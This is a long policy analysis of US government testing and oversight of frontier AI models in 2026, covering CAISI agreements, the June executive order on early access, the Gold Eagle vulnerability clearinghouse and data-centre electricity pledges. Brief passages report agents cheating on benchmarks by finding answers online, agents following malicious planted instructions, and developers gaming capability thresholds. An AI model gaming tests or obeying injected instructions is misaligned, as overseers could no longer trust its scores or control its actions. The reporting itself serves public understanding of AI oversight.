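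CAISI has also worked on how to test agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft that covers both language models and agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and developers can get very different scores from the same benchmark if they run it differently. An article on CAISI's research blog discusses one danger, cheating. For example, an agent with internet access may find the answer to a test problem online and earn a high score for an ability it doesn't have.

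The October practices, which NSA (2026) announced jointly with CAISI and CISA, address the more urgent problem of responding to incidents involving AI agents. According to gHale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026), the ten practices are for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They apply especially to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. Companies often give CAISI such models, so the practices presumably apply to CAISI too.

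CAISI does all this on $10 million a year, according to a November report by the Associated Press. Sam Altman has said that training GPT-4, a 2023 model, cost more than $100 million. NIST's page about the office doesn't list the number of staff. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that no federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth that the administration's plans require. It recommends a new federally funded laboratory, with CAISI as a base of expertise. The proposal may be right about scale, but a new laboratory would take years to set up, and more money for the existing office would help sooner.

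### What companies agree to

NIST has announced testing agreements with five developers:

- 29 August 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI
- 5 May 2026: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI

The first two companies signed agreements with the old Safety Institute under Biden. CAISI later renegotiated those agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. NIST has not explained how the terms changed.

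The agreements are fairly informal in legal terms. The 2024 agreements were memoranda of understanding, which usually record what two parties intend to do and which courts seldom enforce. NIST calls the 2026 ones only "agreements". CAISI used a more formal option, a cooperative research and development agreement, with the non-profit group OpenMined for research on testing models without exposing private data, as described in NIST's *Announcement*. Congress created this type of contract in the 1980s. It allows a federal laboratory to contribute staff and equipment but not to pay its partner, and the laboratory can keep some results confidential for up to five years.

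A company that signs lets CAISI evaluate its models before and after release. According to NIST, developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Testers need these versions to find out what a model can do, because if the ordinary version refuses a question about a toxin, they can't tell whether the model could have answered it. This matters because someone who stole the model could remove its refusals. Testing whether the safeguards work requires the ordinary version. NIST's announcement does not mention access to training data or to a company's internal records.

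The government can use the results quite widely. Experts from other agencies may take part in the tests, and they give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow work in classified settings. This work is separate from the NSA's classified tests under the June 2026 order. NIST says the information is shared to support "voluntary product improvements" by the company and to help the government clearly understand what AI can do and how American AI compares with foreign AI. CAISI can't stop a developer from releasing a model, even if it tells the developer that the model is dangerous.

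Companies have some protection. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets without authorisation, and a company can ask an agency to withhold confidential business information from public records requests. But these rules mainly restrict disclosure to outsiders. NIST's announcement does not prevent an agency from using what it learns to decide what to buy or which exports to restrict. CAISI has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, evaluate AI products that federal agencies may buy, so a developer with government customers has a reason to stay on good terms with CAISI.

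NIST didn't explain in its announcement how a company can leave its agreement. Memoranda of this kind usually let either side withdraw after giving notice. In practice, a company could withhold its next model, and the government would have no obvious way to compel it. NIST doesn't promise to publish the test results, so outsiders might not notice for months if a company dropped out.

Companies that sign see some advantages in the agreements. *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced Microsoft's agreement and a similar one in Britain, and described rigorous testing as essential to trust in advanced AI. Government testers also know things that companies don't, especially about weapons and foreign hackers.

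### What the tests found

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or roughly two a month since the first agreements. Some were of leading models that had not yet been released. NIST has published only a few of the evaluations.

The most detailed public results on American models are from late 2024, when the institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. On 40 public cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best earlier model in the test. The difference of four challenges showed progress but was too small to measure it precisely. These models are now far behind the most advanced ones, and the scores are mainly useful as an example of what a published result can look like.

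In 2025 CAISI's testing found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI said it had fixed within one business day. This is probably the best evidence that the agreements improve safety directly. But OpenAI had a strong interest in fixing those flaws, and it is less clear what would happen if a finding delayed a profitable release.

CAISI has published much more about Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. In December NIST (2025) published another evaluation, which included a score for how often a model's answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points.

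NIST's next large evaluation, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, put the model about eight months behind the frontier. The Korean news site Digital Today reported that the testers used nine benchmarks in five areas. DeepSeek released the model in April 2026, and it performed similarly to OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. V4 Pro scored about 200 points higher than Kimi K2.5, from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI.

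In CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a 400-point increase means a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task (NIST, 2026). A model that solves half the tasks has even odds, and 400 more points would raise them to ten to one, or about 91%. If the DeepSeek evaluation used the same scale, a 200-point lead multiplies the odds by about 3.2, which would take a model from 50% to about 76%. The scale is useful because it combines many tests in one number, but a model with an average score can still be unusually good at one dangerous task.

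The GLM-5.2 assessment also found that the model may be more resistant to hijacking and to attempts to bypass its safeguards than other Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. But NIST warned that people who run such a model on their own computers can still get round its safeguards. NIST (2026) noted that the full report drew on the developer's own published results as well as CAISI's tests.

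In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute also examined Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, before the planned release of its weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model performed far below the newest frontier models on early cyber tests.

CAISI's mandate includes promoting American AI abroad, so it has an interest in finding Chinese models weak. That is a reason to read these reports with some care, but I wouldn't dismiss the findings because of it.

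The Kimi test had a foreign partner, the GLM-5.2 report included a favourable result, and anyone can download open-weight models and repeat much of the work.

The imbalance in publication matters more. CAISI publishes long reports on models from Chinese developers, who have no agreement with it, while most results from American companies' voluntary tests stay between the companies and the government. American companies probably give early access partly because the results are confidential, since a company would hesitate to hand over an unreleased model if a bad result might appear in the news the next day. But with most results confidential, customers and independent researchers can't use most of CAISI's work to compare American models or check whether a company acted on a warning.

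### Meta outside the agreements

By June 2026 the administration had been emailing Meta to press it to submit its most capable models for security review, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). The report described Meta as the only major American developer that had not agreed. That description leaves out Amazon, which also builds large models and is not among the five developers that NIST has named.

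Meta doesn't seem to have objected in principle. A TechRadar headline quoted a line, presumably from the company, saying "We hope to sign the agreement soon" (Hale, 2026). Meta was also less isolated than the word "holdout" suggests, since it was only seven weeks behind Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, though almost two years behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

The pressure on Meta consisted of emails and unwelcome publicity. There is no public sign that the government fined the company, cancelled a contract or delayed a product, so the agreements still looked voluntary in June, in the sense that companies weren't penalized for not signing. Meta's case is a weak test, however, because the company said it hoped to sign soon, which gave officials little reason to punish it. A firm refusal from a company with large government contracts would be a better test.

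Neither NIST nor Meta appears to have announced an agreement by early December 2026. Meta signed the Accord in September, but the Accord requires only an external auditor or evaluator of the company's choice. Meta could meet that requirement without showing CAISI an unreleased model.

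## The June 2026 order on early government access to new models

The White House was setting up a second way for the government to see models early while officials were emailing Meta about CAISI's tests. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, puts the NSA in charge instead of NIST and covers only a model's ability to attack computer systems. It called for a voluntary framework within 60 days. Officials met that deadline but then decided not to publish the framework.

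### Why an administration opposed to regulation issued it

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems on its own. The company shared it with about 50 organisations, which used it to repair their software. An attacker with the same model could exploit the same flaws with less work, because a defender must also write a repair, test it and get every user to install it. It therefore mattered a great deal who got such a model first and how much of a head start they had.

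Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the June order and a national security memorandum of the same week as a shift to a "more cautious, custodial stance" after Trump had at first given the industry a relatively free hand. The shift was visible by early May. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the National Cyber Director's office had met technology companies, security firms and trade groups to discuss Mythos Preview and similar models. One plan would have required the Pentagon to test models before federal, state or local governments used them. Some officials preferred a system that gave the government first access to new models but no power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The order is much closer to the second plan.

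The White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign a first version of the order, but shelved it on 21 May. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, attributed the decision to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". (Doomers are people who expect AI to end in catastrophe.) Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" to get in the way of America's lead over China.

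Twelve days later he signed a nearly identical text. The main known change cut the period of government access from up to 90 days to up to 30. The clause against mandatory licensing was already in the May draft, so it wasn't a concession to the objectors. Some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it. Both versions ruled out such a system. Presumably the objectors cared about delay, or doubted that a 90-day review would stay voluntary for long.

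### What section 3 asks of each side

Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified way to measure models' cyber abilities. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities". The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects a definition to emerge within the classified process, without the public notice and comment that a civilian regulator would normally offer.

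Suppose the NSA gives each model 50 programs with hidden flaws and sets the threshold at breaking into 20 of them. A developer whose model breaks into 23 might learn only that the model is covered, and not the threshold or which programs it broke into, because officials share their assessments "as appropriate". A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall below the threshold, and the government would have to rely on CAISI's separate agreements to examine it.

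Next, a developer may ask whether a model still under development meets the threshold. It may not know what the threshold is, so it has to guess when to ask. The NSA can hardly answer without running the model or trusting the developer's own scores, so some access probably comes before the official access period begins. The order promises confidentiality and protection of intellectual property for covered models, but has no such provision for models that officials are still testing to find out whether they are covered. It also sets no deadline for an answer, as Wilson Sonsini pointed out.

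If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. Access could mean putting a copy of the model on government computers or letting officials connect to the developer's computers. The difference matters because a copy could be stolen. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warned that gathering sensitive model details and data on cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers. It also said the review period might not always be long enough to find the risks. Section 3 doesn't provide for a pass or a fail. If officials find something alarming, they can tell the developer, but the developer can still release the model.

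The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, the organisations that get the model before everyone else. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences first. A separate part of the order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws. The order has no rule for settling disagreements over which organisations to choose. One such disagreement had already occurred that spring, when the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations, partly on national security grounds.

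Early access to a new model is valuable to a bank or a security firm, so the choice of partners also affects competition. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that roughly 100 organisations had access to such models by early August, under unpublished criteria. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) would have the government publish its criteria and add an independent assessment.

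Section 3 ends with the clause against "mandatory governmental licensing" and similar requirements. The clause limits only what "this section" authorises, so it does not affect powers under other laws, such as export controls. Under Section 5, the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer that thought officials had made participation mandatory would need to sue under another law.

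### When the 30 days run

Under the order, the government can have access to new models for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner, with the remaining partners getting access next and the public after them. Many reports described the 30 days as a preview before a model's public release.

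Take an imaginary company, Marlowe, that plans to release a model called Kestrel to the public on 15 June 2027:

- 1 March: Marlowe asks whether Kestrel passes the NSA's threshold.
- 22 March: the NSA answers that it does.
- 1 April: Marlowe gives the government access.
- 1 May: the 30 days are over, and Marlowe gives Kestrel to two banks, a power company and a maker of hospital software.
- 15 June: Marlowe releases Kestrel to the public.

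The government gets Kestrel 75 days before the public does. Only the first 30 of those days result from the order. The other 45 are the early access period that Marlowe chose to give its partners, and it could have chosen a shorter one, such as a week.

The Congressional Research Service described the sequence correctly. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, instead wrote that the order concerned access before "public release", and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) used similar wording. If the 30 days ran up to the public release, Marlowe would first show Kestrel to the government on 16 May, 15 days after the banks received it. Officials could not warn Marlowe before the model left the company, and they would have helped to choose partners for a model they hadn't tested.

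The framework may have made this less clear. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the fullest account of its contents, reported that officials encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to public release. That makes sense for testing, because Marlowe may keep training Kestrel until June, and the version officials saw in April could be noticeably worse at hacking than the one on sale. But sharing a nearly finished model leaves the partners less time with it before release. Marlowe could delay releasing the finished Kestrel for 75 days, which would be expensive, or shorten the partners' head start. The order doesn't require a second review of a model that has changed since its first. De Mooy thinks a serious framework would have to detect such changes.

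### How three companies came to edit the framework

On 2 July, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that officials and companies were negotiating benchmarks, timelines and who would get access in the US and abroad. An announcement was supposedly possible within a week but took a month. The delay isn't surprising, since three groups within the government had spent months fighting over who should oversee the models.

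The National Cyber Director's office reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three companies sent back joint edits, according to the law blog Data Privacy and Security Insider. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, dated the edits to late July. Rivals rarely cooperate this way, but the three shared an interest in a short and predictable review.

Only one of the companies' requests is public. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, also citing Politico, reported that the companies wanted to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and that the White House agreed. In an A/B test, a company compares two versions of a product by giving them to different groups. The concession is harmless if the groups are a few hundred employees, but if they are a million customers who don't know that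 they are using an unreleased model, a company could put a powerful model into wide use before the government had seen it. The framework may well distinguish between these cases, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

On Monday 3 August an official announced that the framework had been ready by the 1 August deadline. Government staff reviewed it with industry the next day. Forlini's sources said that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended the meeting, and Fortune reported that Google did too. Forlini called the document a draft and wasn't sure it was final, although the White House had called it complete. Both descriptions could be true if officials planned to keep revising it.

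### What has leaked about the framework

According to Axios' sources, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights, so people can use it only through the developer. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Taken literally, "national security risk" is broader than the order's cyber threshold and could include risks from biological weapons, so the two documents may not cover the same models.

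The rules for handling a model seem more definite. Only some government employees could use it during the review, and it would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who had access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, so a developer might have to satisfy several offices with different concerns.

The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. The exclusion is its most debatable known feature. The case for testing before release is stronger for open-weight models, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model or tighten its safeguards. Testing open-weight models before release is also feasible, as the early test of Kimi K3 showed.

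There are also reasons to exclude open models. Many are Chinese, and a voluntary American framework wouldn't reach their developers. Reviewing only American open models might send users to Chinese ones. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang favours open models, had staff at the 4 August meetings, and Huang had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Lutnick the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The timing is suggestive, but it isn't evidence that he asked for the exclusion.

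How much the framework helps defenders depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. If the lag in hacking were close to the eight months that CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an unreviewed open model would reach the level of a newly covered closed one within a year. Defenders would have some months to prepare for those hacking abilities, after which the framework would no longer help against them.

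Axios' sources also expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems, which would spare them the cost of a review. But a small company with a rapidly improving model may need to know where the threshold lies. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. She also reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the rules.

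### The senators' letter of 3 August

Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to six senior officials on the day of the White House's announcement. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) contains nine questions, which in short are:

1. What process and standards decide whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict?
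2. Which laws would the government use to restrict it?
3. Which agencies and officials decide?
4. Can independent experts take part in the benchmarking?
5. How can a company present evidence, get a decision on time, and appeal?
6. When does the government impose, narrow or lift restrictions, and how does it tell a single trick for getting round safeguards from a dangerous ability?
7. What legal basis do officials have when they ask a company to change a model, and how do they record such requests?
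8. How will the government avoid cutting off American customers, allies and infrastructure operators?
9. Could its restrictions push customers towards Chinese models?

The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days of receiving the letter, with a classified annex if necessary. They didn't oppose reviews of models, but they wanted Congress to put a framework into law.

The senators mainly argued that customers may build on Chinese models if they can't predict when Washington will restrict American ones. The letter's evidence for this is thin. The senators noted that a Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the government suspended access to two Anthropic models in June, but a share price reflects what investors expect, and customers may behave differently. They also described a company that turned to a Chinese model while investigating a break-in because American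 models refused to help. That is a real drawback of cautious safeguards, but it has little to do with secret rules unless the developers made their models more cautious for fear of the government, as the senators suspected.

The argument is still plausible. A hospital choosing a supplier for five years has good reason to prefer one whose product won't suddenly become unavailable.

### Secrecy against disclosure

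The order classifies the tests and the threshold. It does not classify the framework itself, as Constantin (2026) noted in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, but the White House chose not to release it. An official gave Axios little explanation, saying that documents being unclassified didn't "mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

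There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Campus Technology explained that detailed cyberattack benchmarks could show malicious people how to evaluate or improve their own systems. Developers could also raise a model's score by training it on published test problems, and the score would then mean little.

Setting the threshold is harder. De Mooy wants the government to publish one while keeping its methods secret, and cites export controls as a precedent. For decades those rules have set public limits, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a chip, so that companies could work out their own duties. AI has no equally clear measure. The usual candidate is the computing power used in training, and Biden's 2023 order drew the line at 10^26 operations. De Mooy concedes that developers can stay just under such a line, and that further training that uses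 little computing power can make a model more dangerous without crossing it. She would use a public number only to decide which models need a closer look.

A developer that knew the exact capability threshold might also train its model to score just below it. This is a fair reason to keep the number from developers, but a poor reason to tell developers and keep it from everyone else, since only developers can game it.

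I think the case for keeping the procedure secret is weak. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing how many days the NSA has to reply, who sits on the review or how a company can appeal. Officials may reasonably want to revise a new procedure without a public fight over every change, and NIST's slow rounds of comment show that openness can cause delays. But that would justify keeping the procedure secret for a few months, not the lack of any plan to publish it.

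Secrecy about procedure makes favoritism hard to detect. If the government reviews Marlowe's model for 30 days and a rival's similar model for ten, the rival's model may have been easier to test, or the rival's chief executive may get on better with the president. Neither Marlowe nor Congress can tell which. Wilson Sonsini concluded that developers have little ability to challenge a designation when the record is classified and no standard is defined. De Mooy's remedy includes four measures that would not reveal any test problems: written reasons, an appeal to another authority, release by default when the time runs out, and yearly public figures on how many models the government reviewed and with what result.

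Critics who disagree about regulation both object to the secrecy. Fortune (2026) quoted Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." It also quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who saw a "de facto licensing regime" taking shape behind closed doors. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders had dismissed the order as voluntary and nearly useless. The scheme's text would help to show whether Thierer or Sanders is right about how strong it is.

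Administration officials also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause can't have covered every report, because those on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July.

### Which models have gone through it

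The White House still hadn't released the framework by 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published that day, said it was unclear which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question is a practical problem for Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests new models. Leaks to Axios describe parts of the framework but can't replace its full text.

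The companies with access to the details include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to an article carried by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Having access does not mean a company submits its models. Meta attended the 4 August meeting even though it had no announced testing agreement with CAISI.

OpenAI has given the clearest confirmation. At the start of September, Sam Altman said the administration had reviewed Astra, which was about to be released, and that the process was voluntary: "But we of course did it." Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at its own "critical" level of cyber capability, so it was the kind of model the order was meant for. Altman called the review a "productive process". His remarks did not cover how long the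 government had the model, what it found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

OpenAI and Google were already cooperating with government reviews of new models before the framework was complete. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6, and Google said on 21 July that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

It is less certain that the government had early access to Google's next major model, Gemini 4 Argon. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced it on 30 September as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, reported that trusted cyber defenders got it first, with paying customers to follow. That matches the last two stages of the order's sequence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*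 (2026) has sections on a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program and on independent external testing, including for cybersecurity. Neither the staged release nor the external testing establishes that the government had early access, because Anthropic was releasing a model to selected defenders before the order existed, and an external tester can be a private firm.

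## What the partnerships are meant to do for infrastructure and the public

Early access for chosen defenders is one part of a broader plan. In the June order, the White House announced a single policy "to promote AI innovation and security" by working with the private sector. Official statements tend to combine three separate aims under that heading: protecting existing infrastructure, such as hospitals and water systems; building new infrastructure for AI, mainly data centres and the power plants that supply them; and spreading the benefits of AI, especially to science and schools. Progress on one aim is no evidence of progress on the others, since a new data centre, for example, doesn't make a rural hospital harder to hack.

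### How the clearinghouse handles a software flaw

Section 2(d) of the order gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators, who take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July 2026, 12 days late, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle would use the government's "existing authorities and resources", which presumably means no new money.

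Suppose three companies each plan to point an AI model at the same free file-transfer program, which hundreds of hospitals and water utilities use. Officials described a process to reporters, in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, that would go roughly like this:

1. Scanning: the clearinghouse finds out about the overlap, so one company scans the program and the other two look elsewhere. Officials call this "deconfliction".
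2. Intake: the company finds a flaw and reports it through VINCE, an online platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.
3. Validation: software and analysts check that the flaw is real and that nobody has reported it already.
4. Triage: engineers from government and industry decide how urgent it is.
5. Repair: the program's developers write a patch, perhaps with help from those engineers.
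6. Distribution: hospitals and utilities receive the patch and install it.

The clearinghouse has little control over the last two steps. It coordinates repairs but doesn't direct companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The plan therefore relies on software companies to write patches and on operators to install them before an attacker finds the same flaw (Mayer Brown, 2026). At the launch, Gold Eagle was already taking in reports, but officials were still building a way to pass them on without leaks.

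Specialists who spoke to the trade press a month later expected the early steps to help least. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said that deconfliction "only works on the people inside the tent". Researchers outside the group will keep scanning whatever they like. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, thought the worry about validation was outdated because organisations had become much better at telling real flaws from AI-generated nonsense.

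They saw more value in the later steps. The government knows which industries foreign hackers and criminal gangs target, so it can tell developers which flaws to patch first. It can also tell operators what to do when they can't patch, which is common with custom-built industrial machinery. For example, a utility might disconnect a vulnerable controller from the internet until its next planned shutdown.

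Gold Eagle also creates a risk, because a database of serious, unrepaired flaws is one of the best things a hacker could steal. Moussouris called it a "bug jackpot". She also doubted that Carnegie Mellon's coordination centre had enough analysts, and without them reports could wait for weeks or months. Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor saw no need for the clearinghouse. He argued that private groups were doing the job well, and that Congress had given the public role to CISA, which the administration then cut back. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, CISA's answer to his first point is that Gold Eagle supplements private efforts and doesn't replace them.

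Its legal basis is also weak. A company that reports a flaw might worry about lawsuits, or about antitrust law if it works with competitors. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces both risks, and in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) the law firm Wiley advised companies to check whether the act covers what they do through Gold Eagle. The act was due to expire on 30 September. Congress extended it only to 11 December 2026, while banks, utilities and other industries asked for an extension to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). A White House official said in July that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

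### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its models had found. Infosecurity Magazine gave the count as 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. On those figures, developers had fixed about 4% of the total.

The final repair rate may be higher than that. Some of the reports were probably recent, and people who find flaws usually give developers about 90 days before publishing them. Developers may also have repaired flaws without anyone updating the ledger. But even if the true number of repairs were five times as high, nearly four-fifths of the flaws would remain. The count also leaves out whether hospitals have installed the patches, and a flaw marked fixed is still open at every hospital that hasn't.

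A clearinghouse could ease this problem but not solve it. Suppose a volunteer who maintains a program can fix ten flaws a month but receives 40 reports, half of them duplicates. If the clearinghouse removes the duplicates, she still gets 20 real flaws a month, and after six months 60 are waiting. Good triage helps by making sure those 60 are the least dangerous. But the queue keeps growing by ten a month, and only more people or better tools for writing and testing patches will stop that.

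Critics had made this point before VulnCheck's count. A July commentary in CyberScoop warned that the clearinghouse could discover more problems than it solved unless its designers built it around patching. Luta Security compared a disclosure programme that cannot process reports to "an organism without a digestive system". CISA seems to accept much of the argument. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, called in August for "ruthless prioritization". After the June order, the agency also issued a binding directive that has federal civilian agencies concentrate on the flaws attackers are most likely to exploit. The directive does not cover private hospitals or utilities.

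Time matters as much as volume. The security firm Mandiant reported in March that patches arrived on average seven days after attackers had a working exploit. A clearinghouse that cut that delay by two days would still leave defenders five days behind, but the same two days might be enough to patch flaws that attackers haven't discovered yet before they can exploit them.

None of the official announcements at the launch gave the number of reports received or patches delivered. Moussouris recommended setting a baseline at the start, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". The most useful figures would be the median times from report to patch and from patch to installation for software that critical infrastructure uses. A count of flaws found would look impressive but be less useful, because it could rise while everyone became less safe.

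### AI tools for hospitals, community banks and utilities

Big banks were among the first users of Mythos and didn't have to wait for an executive order to get it. In April, several of their chief executives met Anthropic's leaders, the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve to discuss it. Community banks don't have such meetings, but Section 2(c) of the order directed CISA to make security tools easier for small operators to get. American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models* reported that community bankers welcomed it.

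The order requires less than that headline suggests. CISA must "facilitate access" to tools and services, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order doesn't specify how many banks or hospitals should get access, or who pays. A small operator might get a frontier model directly if officials and the developer choose it as a trusted partner, but it is more likely to get a security company's product built on one. Cybersecurity Dive described the order as a major test for CISA, which had lost staff.

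The most concrete help for rural hospitals so far has come from another office, that of the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. On 26 October 2026 he opened a six-month pilot in South Carolina called Project Lifeline 250 (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina*). Companies including Cisco, Microsoft and Zscaler provide free services to help defend hospital networks, install backup devices so that a hospital can keep treating patients after an attack, and find and replace risky old equipment. Cairncross's office had already started a similar pilot for water systems in Texas.

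Backup devices and new equipment may well be what these hospitals need most, though they have nothing to do with frontier AI. A scanner that lists 300 flaws is of little use to a hospital with one computer technician to fix them. The pilots are also too small and too short. The office hasn't announced what will happen after six months, when a hospital may have come to depend on services it can't afford. It has publicly worked only with Republican-led states.

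Trade associations fill some of the gap. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, told members in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* that it would pass on useful findings and that they could also apply to join the clearinghouse. S&P Global reported that the American Public Power Association, which represents local utilities, has its own programme to assess and improve their defences. A small utility is more likely to act on a warning from an association it already knows than on one from the Treasury, so these bodies could matter a good deal for the last step, getting patches installed.

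### Data centres and who pays for their electricity

Trump has promoted AI construction since the second day of his term, when he hosted the announcement of Stargate in January 2025. Through this venture, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle planned to invest up to $500 billion in data centres over four years. That July, Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to offer federal land for them. Reuters reported that he and the executives again backed expanding data centres at the September 2026 meeting that produced the Accord. None of the Accord's four layers covers electricity, water or the towns near a site, so the companies' promises on those subjects were made outside it.

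The main one is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed at the White House on 4 March 2026. Its terms are fairly specific for a White House pledge. The companies promised to:

- build, bring or buy the new power supply that their data centres need, and pay its full cost
- pay for the new lines and other grid upgrades that serve those data centres
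- negotiate separate electricity rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power set aside for them whether or not they use it
- hire and train people locally
- make backup generators available to the grid in emergencies, where possible.

Some companies made similar promises before the March pledge. In January, Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover its costs, not to ask for local property tax breaks, and to put back more water than it uses. Anthropic, which did not sign the pledge, promised in February to cover increases in consumers' electricity prices caused by its data centres.

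The promise to pay for unused power is perhaps the most important. Suppose a utility spends $600 million on lines and a substation for one data centre and plans to recover the money over 30 years. If the owner leaves after ten years, having paid only a third, the utility will ask its other customers for the remaining $400 million. A contract that requires the owner to keep paying prevents this, but only while it lasts. Meta's agreement in Louisiana, which predates the pledge, lasts 15 years, while the gas plants the utility is building to serve its data centre could run for 30 or more.

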